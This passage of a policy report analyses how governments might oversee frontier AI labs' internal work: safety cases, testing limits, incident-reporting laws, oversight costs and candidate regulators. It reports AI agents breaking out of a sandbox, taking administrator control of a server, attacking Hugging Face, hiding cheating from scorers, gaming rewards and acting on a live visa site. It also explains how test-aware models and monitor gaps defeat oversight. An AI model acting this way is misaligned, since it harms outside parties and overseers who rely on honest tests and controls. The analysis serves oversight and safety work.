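Kwon and Casper recommend considering continuous logs of how a lab changes and tests its systems, with automated monitoring to supplement human review. Such logs would let an inspector reconstruct a decision weeks later. They would need protection from the models as well as the company, since an agent with administrator control of a server might be able to alter the server's records. A lab could send copies to a separate system that none of its agents can change.

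### What a safety case would have to prove

An inspector who sees all of a lab's work still has to decide whether it is safe enough. One method, common in other dangerous industries, is for the lab to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is acceptably safe. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument.

Suppose a lab wants a new model to run experiments on its research computers for 30 days. A much simplified case might read:

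- **Claim:** the model will not reach computers outside the research network.
- **Barrier:** the network blocks connections to the internet. In tests, expert attackers got through in 1 of 100 attempts.
- **Alarm:** a monitor cuts off any attempt to get out. It caught 98 of 100 attempts that the lab staged.
- **Conclusion:** if the barrier and the alarm fail independently, an attempt succeeds with a probability of 1/100 × 2/100, or 1 in 5,000.

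A good reviewer would question the assumption that the barrier and the alarm fail independently. If the same server runs both, a model that takes over the server defeats both, and its chance of success could be as high as 1 in 100. The reviewer would also ask how many attempts to expect. If each attempt had a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, a swarm of agents that made 10,000 attempts would succeed about twice.

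Labs have often argued that a model could not do serious harm even if it tried. Gomez and colleagues point out that this argument weakens as models become more capable. The lab must then argue instead that its controls will hold, but filters and trained refusals are known to miss some attempts.

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that a lab should have to make a safety case before frontier training continues. The lab would have to show that continuing is safe, whereas under an emergency power officials must show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it. The requirement would amount to a licence for the next stage of training if a government agency had to approve the safety case, but it would resemble the company policies that labs already follow if the lab's own managers could approve it.

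A case for continuing to train would also be harder to prove than the example above, because it concerns a model that does not exist yet. The lab would have to predict how the model might change and explain how it would detect a surprise in time. It could instead make a narrower case for one stage at a time, such as the next two weeks of training, and renew it using the latest checkpoint, but a reviewer would then need to work almost as fast as the lab.

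The pending proposals leave much of this judgement to methods that nobody has settled. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and the under secretary would have to revoke the licence if advances in technology made those benchmarks and methods obsolete. Before halting a model, the commerce secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had already published relevant methods. Otherwise, the secretary could issue a final order without an assessment, but would still have to explain the decision in writing.

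*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give federal agencies six months to create a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale would be based on the biosafety levels used for laboratories and a similar system for nuclear sites. A shared scale would make it harder for a lab to choose a convenient standard. But officials can classify a nuclear site largely by the amount and type of radioactive material it holds. An AI model has no comparable quantity, so its place on the scale would still depend on tests.

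### What tests can and cannot show

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. In OpenAI's trial with decoy targets, Astra never went after them. If a model behaves well in every one of *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about

3 / n

Even after 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean up to 200 failures among 20,000 agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July, so a failure rate that seems negligible to one user can matter a great deal inside a lab.

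Tests also cover only what their designers thought of. A tester can check whether an agent attacks a decoy, but might not think to check whether it will set up a message board and recruit hundreds of other agents. When a test finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have used the instructions, tools or amount of time needed to bring it out.

A model that recognises tests is a more serious problem, because it can behave well only when it is being checked. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of its ordinary work, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will break the rules in only 0.5% of tests, so an evaluator will think it breaks them a twentieth as often as it does. The July agents looked for ways to hide their cheating from the scorer, which indicates how a model might act if it knew it was being tested.

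Testers can try to make tests look more like ordinary work, although a more capable model may notice smaller clues. They can also examine a lab's records of what its agents did over the past month. Those records come from real tasks, where a model would have less reason to change its behavior for evaluators. Only someone with access to internal use could check them, which is a strong argument for embedded evaluators or inspectors. But the records would not show how the model would behave after the lab gave it a new permission.

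Kwon and Casper warn that if particular results trigger an assessment, labs may also train their models to avoid those results. A regulator could keep some tests secret or change them often, but that would make it harder to compare models.

For now, outsiders can judge a lab's controls more reliably than its models. An inspector can try to get out of a sandbox, set off an alarm and time the response, or ask staff to shut down an experiment. None of these tests requires knowing the model's goals. Such tests might well have exposed the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face break-in, but they would protect much less against a model that had already corrupted its successor without leaving the sandbox.

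### The July break-in under six sets of rules

On Monday 20 July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. The table assumes that each law or proposal was already in force that day and that OpenAI and its models met the size thresholds.

| Rule | Is the break-in covered? | Who must be told | Latest date | Who could order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Doubtful | California's Office of Emergency Services | 4 August, if covered | Nobody |
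| New York RAISE Act | Doubtful | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 23 July, if covered | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably, as a loss of control | The under secretary of commerce for AI security | 23 July | The commerce secretary, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | The Department of Homeland Security | 4 August, if covered | The Department of Homeland Security, if covered |
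| American AI Security Act | Apparently not | Nobody | None | Nobody, though a review could delay a release |
| Anthropic draft | Probably, if it counts as a major incident | The Commerce Department | Unclear | A federal judge, at the department's request, for an imminent danger |

The doubt about SB 53 comes from its definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. The damage was also far below the level of a catastrophic risk. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer, under much the same conditions as in the FRONTIER Act. California could argue that the agents' efforts to hide their methods were deception of this kind. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and did nothing close to mass harm. New York's definition appears to follow California's, so the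 same argument would arise there.

The duty to report is clearer under the FRONTIER Act because the act does not require an injury. OpenAI's discovery on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible would have been enough to start the 72-hour reporting period.

The reporting deadline could have run from an earlier event, on 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. If that was a loss of control, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under a 15-day deadline, the report could have waited until 20 July. The bill does not define "loss of control", which matters as much as the deadline because OpenAI could have treated the 5 July episode as a security fault that it had already fixed.

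It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act, also in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover the incident. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the sandbox and attacked a real company. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" does not require a controlled environment and that the agents were still taking the test. In any case, the access test would probably exclude the research prototype, and the revenue test might exclude GPT-5.6 Sol.

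As described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act has no separate duty to report an incident. The NSA might have learned of the break-in when OpenAI next submitted a model, but it would never have received the prototype for review.

The row for the Anthropic draft is the least certain because it relies on press accounts of an unpublished text. The 72-hour limit in those accounts applies to outside evaluators, and it would have started on 20 July only if one of them happened to be finishing an assessment then.

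An order to halt looks possible only under the FRONTIER Act and the Anthropic draft, and both would require a danger far greater than the damage at Hugging Face. Officials would have to argue that the break-in revealed a risk of mass harm from the same agents. OpenAI kept the prototype running until 25 July, so an order in the first few days could have stopped it.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. It is unclear whether the company also filed a report under SB 53, the only one of the six rules then in force. The answer may not become public, because California exempts these reports from public-records requests and will anonymise the annual summaries it must publish from January 2027.

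## What oversight of internal work would cost

Oversight would take up a lab's time even in a year when none of its agents broke into a computer system. Opponents of early oversight worry that it would slow research, shrink the American lead over China, expose secrets and shield the largest labs from smaller rivals. There is more evidence about the effect on research speed than about the other three concerns, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in 2026 and published accounts of what happened.

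### Why approval during development could be slow

Requiring approval during development would delay a lab's research, while a review at release delays only the finished product. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime in which a lab needs approval before it releases an advanced model.

Suppose a release review takes 30 days. The product reaches customers 30 days late, but research continues. If a lab instead needs five approvals while it builds a model, each takes 10 days, and work stops each time, the product and the research could both end up 50 days late. If a regulator required a new approval after every significant change, the lab could need far more than five, because engineers retrain internal models constantly.

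Stopping a training run also leaves expensive equipment idle. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, the lab loses $4.8 million a day until it restarts the run or finds other work for the chips. The lab can keep the training already done by resuming from a saved checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, and resumed from a checkpoint from before the problem, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

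Dario Amodei's proposed wait before a lab uses a new model to build its successors would directly slow research. In *AI*, a newsletter post about Amodei's latest essay, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version of this "speed limit" on itself. The lab could keep working with its older models during the wait, so a 14-day hold should delay its progress by less than 14 days.

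### What the 2026 pauses cost

The companies' own pauses are the closest thing to a trial of such rules. Several involved reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and simulated tools that a model practises on.

| Company | When in 2026 | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Changes to its main reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| OpenAI | After the July break-in | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
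| OpenAI | Summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some |
| OpenAI | September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It did estimate that the new monitoring needs computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when they run. This is less than 20% of the company's whole computing budget, since OpenAI does not monitor everything it runs in this way.

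Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports an outside estimate that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the break-in. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that would put the company's cash burn at about $5 million an hour, so even the high end of the estimate equals less than three hours of cash burn. The estimate leaves out lost research time and the work of the engineers who rebuilt the systems.

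Anthropic's figures give some idea of the labour involved. In a security drive that began in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Anthropic did this voluntarily before the July incidents, and a regulator that demanded the same standard might have caused similar disruption.

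The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In the week after the company restricted Astra on 7 August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that the other models started with about three times as many chips as Astra. If Astra had 100 units of computing power before the restrictions, it lost about 59, while the others' total rose from about 293 to 343. Overall computing power fell by about 2%. Very little equipment stood idle because researchers had found other uses for the chips.

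That makes restricting one model look like a small burden, but it also means the lab as a whole hardly slowed down. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* makes the second point, noting that the computing power moved even inside a company that wanted its restriction to work. Such a restriction may satisfy somebody who wants to contain one dangerous model, but slowing automated AI research would require a limit that covers every model a lab could switch to. Chips are also a poor measure of progress, because a week of experiments on an older model may teach researchers less than a week on the newest one.

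The September pause was broader because it covered training and internal use of all OpenAI's frontier models. It ended on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those environments to the outside. The company fixed the flaws and will continue to train its frontier models without internet access now that the pause is over. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the "offline world" it built for them.

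None of this delayed OpenAI's releases for long. The company released Astra within a month of its first warning about the model, and GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after training resumed.

### Why a voluntary pause is an imperfect guide

A company that pauses its own work decides what to stop and when to restart it. It has engineers who understand the problem, and it can let harmless work continue. OpenAI reviewed its research workloads individually and restarted some of them fairly quickly. A federal office would have to learn how each workload worked before it could do the same, and it might have other labs waiting. For these reasons, compulsory approval would probably disrupt work more than the voluntary pauses did.

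In other ways they may overstate the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic were making emergency repairs, and much of that work needs to be done only once. A lab that pauses alone also risks losing ground to rivals that continue. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training powerful models if it could not control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). A federal rule would hold both companies to the same standard, so neither would fall behind the other by complying.

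Supporters of oversight can also count the time an earlier inspection might have saved. OpenAI's summer and September pauses both followed security failures. In April, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its main training environments, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. It suspects that fixing them prevented worse incidents. That is the company's judgement of its own work, but in an experiment it ran, a model trained on such flawed tasks became much more willing to attack other systems in simulation.

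Additional review does not guarantee that problems will be caught, however. Anthropic's human reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about training environments as false alarms. Government reviewers who know less about the system could make the same mistake, and the review would then have delayed the lab without any benefit.

### The lead over China

Federal rules would bind American labs but not Chinese ones. If the rules delayed American labs by three months while Chinese labs lost no time, the American lead would shrink by three months. AP reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition.

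Estimates of that lead differ. In September the software company Mozilla put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many of the best come from China. ChinaTalk's December analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts China about six to seven months behind. The two estimates compare different groups of models, so they need not match.

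People who think there is little room to slow down can point out that a single 90-day wait would use up most of a four-month lead over Chinese labs. A rule would also apply to every new model. If oversight delayed American labs by one month per model, they built three models a year, and Chinese labs did not slow down, a lead of six and a half months would disappear in just over two years.

ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that Chinese labs would keep going at full speed. These labs save effort by training on the answers of American models and reusing techniques that American labs have already shown to work. Spies can also steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap. Slower American progress would give Chinese labs less to copy.

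Let *d* be the time that American labs lose and *f* the fraction of the delay that passes on to Chinese labs. The lead then shrinks by

(1 − f) × d

If half the delay passes on, the three months lost each year in the example above would shorten the lead by only a month and a half per year, and the lead would last more than four years. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that *f* is well above zero, though it does not give a value.

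The analysis gives a second reason for calm, which is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. A lab that gives up part of its computing power therefore falls back by less than one might expect. If its supply grows by a factor *g* each year, giving up a share *s* sets it back by about

ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln g years

If a lab's computing power grows fourfold each year, giving up 20% of it would cause a one-time delay of about two months. This estimate assumes that progress depends only on computing power, so it leaves out the time researchers would lose waiting for permission.

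ChinaTalk's findings are less favorable to oversight of internal work than to a review at release. It finds that longer delays before release would probably preserve the real gap between American and Chinese labs and might widen it, because American labs would keep improving while Chinese labs had fewer new models to learn from. Limits on computing power or automated research would take away "a chunk of the US lead", although ChinaTalk thinks the United States would probably stay ahead. Requiring approval during development is more like those limits than like a delay before release. Chinese labs also learn little from an American model that is never released, so delaying that model would mostly hurt its owner.

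Whether the delay from oversight is acceptable therefore depends on which power the government uses. Quarterly reports and security inspections should take little time from research once a lab has set them up. The US lead over China would probably survive an occasional halt as long as OpenAI's in September. A wait of several months before each new model could do internal research is much harder to defend on these figures, unless it also delayed China by most of that time or the two countries agreed to slow down together.

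### Leaks through inspectors and stored reports

The US lead would shrink much faster if somebody stole an American model, and every outsider with access is another person a spy could bribe or deceive. Copying the weights requires access to very large files. Methods are harder to protect because an inspector can remember an idea that saves months of work and may later take a job with a rival.

Stored reports create a separate danger. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal system had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. Anyone who had stolen the findings before the patches could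 have used them to evade the monitors.

Government computers are not especially safe for such documents. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied any files.

This risk varies by proposal. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a model's weights, which could give the government a second copy. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the risk by limiting auditors' copying and note-taking, but it also provides for sharing verifiers' findings with state attorneys general, which could put sensitive material in as many as 50 more offices.

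The safest arrangement would keep the weights on the lab's systems and have the inspector work there. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold its weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. An inspector could work within those limits, using a temporary account that can run tests but cannot export files. Reports could then go to the government with conclusions and selected evidence, while the full logs stayed at the lab for officials to consult. Because the lab could alter or delete the only copy of the logs, officials would need a way to detect changes, such as a digital fingerprint taken when the lab creates them.

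Outsiders can also make a lab more secure. METR and Redwood found weaknesses that already existed and that the company's own agents might have found first.

### Rules that favour large labs

Some critics suspect that the leading labs support regulation because it would hurt their competitors more, a form of regulatory capture. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the labs had asked for a slowdown at a "very suspicious" time, just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices. She also believes their safety concerns are real. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel".

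The economic argument rests on fixed costs. If a safety framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of the budget of a lab that spends $20 billion a year on AI, but 40% of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million. The material OpenAI and Anthropic have published covers security work, monitoring and investigations, and cannot be used to estimate the cost of complying with any of the bills.

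Legislators have tried to answer the argument with revenue and spending thresholds. The start-up in the example would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's annual audits because its AI spending falls far short of $1 billion over three years. A lab just above that threshold, spending about $333 million a year, would pay 6% of its budget for the same audit and staff, compared with 0.1% for the giant. The thresholds therefore protect small firms better than they protect a medium-sized lab trying to catch up. The bill reduces this problem by reserving its most demanding checks for developers that have spent at least $10 billion.

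Very few firms can afford to train a model at that scale, so duties on internal development would not apply to most of the industry. They would also most burden the companies that use AI most in their own research. A required wait before a new model could help build its successor would slow a leader like Anthropic more than a rival that automates little of its research. A company trying to keep competitors out would want the opposite effect.

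Large labs might gain more from influence over the safety standards. The companies that signed the White House accord plan to develop standards together. The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants commitments like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to become widely mandated, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. But if Congress copied one lab's policy into law, that lab would already comply, while its rivals would have to rebuild their safety work around methods chosen for another lab's models. Von Thun prefers public rules like the EU AI Act's, which give people outside the industry more say over what counts as an acceptable risk.

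## Which body should hold the power, and what the law allows

No federal agency now has both the skill to judge an unreleased model and a clear legal right to demand one. Different bills before Congress would give the job of writing and applying the rules to the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security departments or to the NSA. Other proposals would create an independent commission, a board to investigate accidents, or a private body funded by AI companies.

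| Body | Independence | Expertise | Access to secrets | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department office | Answers to a secretary who also promotes the industry | Measurement and model testing, with a small staff | Some, with help from other agencies | Export licences, but no right to demand a model for testing |
| Energy Department office | Answers to the president | National laboratories and very large computers | Strong | None over AI labs |
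| Homeland Security office | Answers to the president | Cyber defence | Good | Limited |
| NSA | Answers to the president and works in secret | Hacking | Strongest | None over AI labs |
| Independent commission | Several members, whom the president could probably dismiss | Would have to recruit | Depends on security clearances | Whatever Congress grants |
| Investigation board | Separate from any regulator | Can borrow specialists for each case | Depends on security clearances | Subpoenas, but no orders to change or stop |
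| Industry-funded body | Depends on the companies' money | Could pay industry salaries | Private staff would need clearances | Can discipline members under a government agency's supervision |

### Existing departments

The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency and can handle the most sensitive findings. In May 2026 the White House considered having it oversee model reviews with the director of national intelligence and the White House cyber office, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Hatheway wants evaluators to look beyond national security to matters such as privacy, which intelligence officials are unlikely to put first. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may prefer to keep secret a software flaw that a lab's model has found. Because the agency works in secret, the public would struggle to tell whether it was too lenient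 or too harsh with a company.

The Energy Department's national laboratories design nuclear weapons, so the department has cleared scientists and long experience guarding secrets. But it also wants AI to speed up its own research, which gives it a conflict of interest. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Commerce Department has a milder conflict. It promotes American exports, and Hatheway notes that its testing centre calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

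The Department of Homeland Security has less of a stake in AI companies' success. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, already works with hospitals, utilities and other organizations that a rogue AI agent might attack. However, CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and it has little experience with biological weapons or with models that deceive their developers.

### CAISSI's condition

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, is the closest thing the United States has to an AI inspector, and it is short of money. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, while Sexton cites $15 million. CAISSI's British counterpart, AISI, gets roughly $80 million. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, a $10 million budget would cover 25 evaluators and leave nothing for computers.

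One investigation like OpenAI's into the July break-in could use up much or all of the centre's budget for the year, based on the outside estimate of that investigation's computing cost.

CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. In April its new director lost the job within days of getting it, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

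Critics fear that the White House could tone down or withhold findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, since a better-funded centre could still keep its results from the public.

The Commerce Department set up the centre in 2023 without a dedicated statute, which left later officials free to change its name, mission and practices. A law could set its budget and require it to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation by a fixed date. If the centre failed to publish, it would be breaking the law, and a court or a congressional committee could ask why. Even with a set budget, the centre would find it harder to hire experts. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into the private sector, whose pay universities cannot match. A government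 office would have the same difficulty.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within days the force had to deal with Anthropic's disclosure that a model the company was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was meant to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

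The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. It then put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a reporting process. Congress has not given the Force any powers, so a lab that ignored the demand would face no specific penalty, though officials could use other tools such as export controls. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that choosing security officials to lead this work favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

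The day after the Force's first formal meeting, the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent, published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. They define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the lab, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving.

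Congress could use this definition to fill the gap in the FRONTIER Act around "loss of control". The server takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July would probably qualify. The practices also cover near-misses, in which an agent nearly escapes its limits, and include keeping logs that are hard to tamper with. Labs may decline to follow any of these practices.

### Boards that investigate but do not regulate

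AI companies now largely investigate their own accidents. Critics say this gives the companies too much control over how those accidents are explained, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Two bills would create an outside investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines why aircraft crash and recommends changes but cannot order them.

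Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members, subject to Senate confirmation. The board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. It would also examine failures of government oversight and run an anonymous system for reporting near-misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

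Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would create a board inside CISA to review major cyber incidents, and a majority of the board's members would have to approve each investigation. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would have no enforcement power and would not assign legal liability. Because it would be part of CISA, the board might hesitate to conclude that CISA had missed a warning, whereas Markey's board would be outside the agencies whose failures it examined.

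The United States has tried something similar for cyberattacks. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year with members from government and private companies. Its best-known report, in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had read US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had cooperated with the review, and the report put public pressure on the company to change.

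The Cyber Safety Review Board had weaknesses that an AI version would need to avoid. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies' goodwill. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs discussed subpoena power at its hearing *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council told senators subpoenas would help when a company had a financial reason to withhold information, and that another witness disagreed. The newspaper also reported that conflicts of interest would be hard to remove because cyber specialists move between government and private firms. AI has even fewer specialists who have never worked for a leading lab.

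The board could also avoid a difficult subject. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had entered several federal agencies, but it reviewed a different software flaw and never produced a SolarWinds report. In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Because the board existed by executive order, the administration could end its work without Congress's consent. An act of Congress would make an AI board harder to abolish, but no harder to weaken by denying it money or members.

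Even a secure board can only make recommendations. The NTSB has urged since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later Congress was still arguing about the equipment, and the NTSB's chairwoman called a House bill "watered-down", according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). A board could explain the Hugging Face break-in thoroughly and still have no power to stop a lab from repeating the mistake.

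Its lack of power could still help it learn more. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report can help prevent the next accident, but can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew. Federal law bars people from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from helping it. Victims can still use facts they gather independently.

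Neither AI bill is aimed at failures that stay inside a lab. Markey's board would concentrate on incidents that affect government systems and critical infrastructure, so it might not cover a case in which an agent corrupted its lab's next model without touching anyone else's computers.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers and is funded by them, under the supervision of the SEC. Labs would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States. Bloomberg reported three days later that the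 White House was reviewing a similar plan.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept the general form of the proposed body but criticise the details. They compare labs that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this conflict by giving public members a majority on its board, but those members' interests can drift towards the industry's. The new body would also have early access to every leading lab's models, which would make it a prime target for spies. Its evaluations could produce findings that are themselves national security secrets, which no FINRA examination has ever done.

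Their main remedy is to divide the work. Funders with no connection to the industry would pay for writing the safety standards, the labs would fund the shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do the evaluations.

They would also tie the labs' funding to access through a multiyear agreement signed by each company, so that it could not quietly withdraw either one. The agreement would include access to "internal, non-deployed systems". That matters because Hassabis's plan relies on the right to deploy for its force, so a lab that kept its best model to itself would have no reason to submit it.

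An agreement still binds only the companies that sign it, and a lab could openly leave when the term ended. Congress could address both problems by making access to a lab's internal models a condition of selling any of its models in the United States. Labs that depend on sales would then have a strong reason to grant access, but labs with no products would not.

The law also limits what a private regulator can do alone. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power without supervision. An industry body that ordered a lab to stop training would probably need a federal official to approve the order first, which again raises the question of who that official answers to.

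### Commissioners the president can dismiss

For most of the past century, Congress created commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has largely removed this option. Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC because their service was inconsistent with his priorities. On 29 June the Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 precedent that had protected them.

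The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises it must be removable at will. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies. An AI commission that licensed training runs or ordered halts would use similar powers, so the president could almost certainly remove its members at will. On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, but it relied on the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI regulator would lack.

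An investigation board has a better but still uncertain chance. The Court cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. But elsewhere in the opinion it endorsed a description of investigative powers as typically executive. Gathering facts for the public and Congress helps the case for Markey's board, but its power to compel private companies to hand over evidence weakens that case.

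Congress can still make a commission harder for one person to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several methods, including Senate confirmation, a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present) and voting rules that require more than a simple majority.

The effect of such rules depends on what happens when the commission cannot act. Suppose a commission has five members, three from the president's party, and needs four votes to halt a model. A president who wanted to protect a lab could make a halt impossible by dismissing the other two members. If the commission instead needed four votes to lift a halt, the same dismissals would leave the halt in place until the Senate confirmed replacements. Under a licensing law, a commission without a quorum could approve nothing, so every lab would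 have to wait. This could happen in practice, since the National Labor Relations Board spent most of 2025 without a quorum after Trump dismissed one of its members.

Federal judges are also independent, because the president cannot dismiss them. Anthropic's draft bill, which would require a judge's order before a halt, therefore looks stronger since the ruling. But a judge could act only if the Commerce Department asked, so the requirement would do more to protect a lab from a hostile president than to protect the public when a president chooses not to act.

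A board of lower-ranking officials would add little protection. Legislation that Senator Mark Warner published in July (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days of enactment. The director of NIST, the commerce secretary and the director of CISA would each choose members. The president can dismiss all three, and *Slaughter* leaves open whether he could also dismiss the people they appoint.

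### What existing law allows

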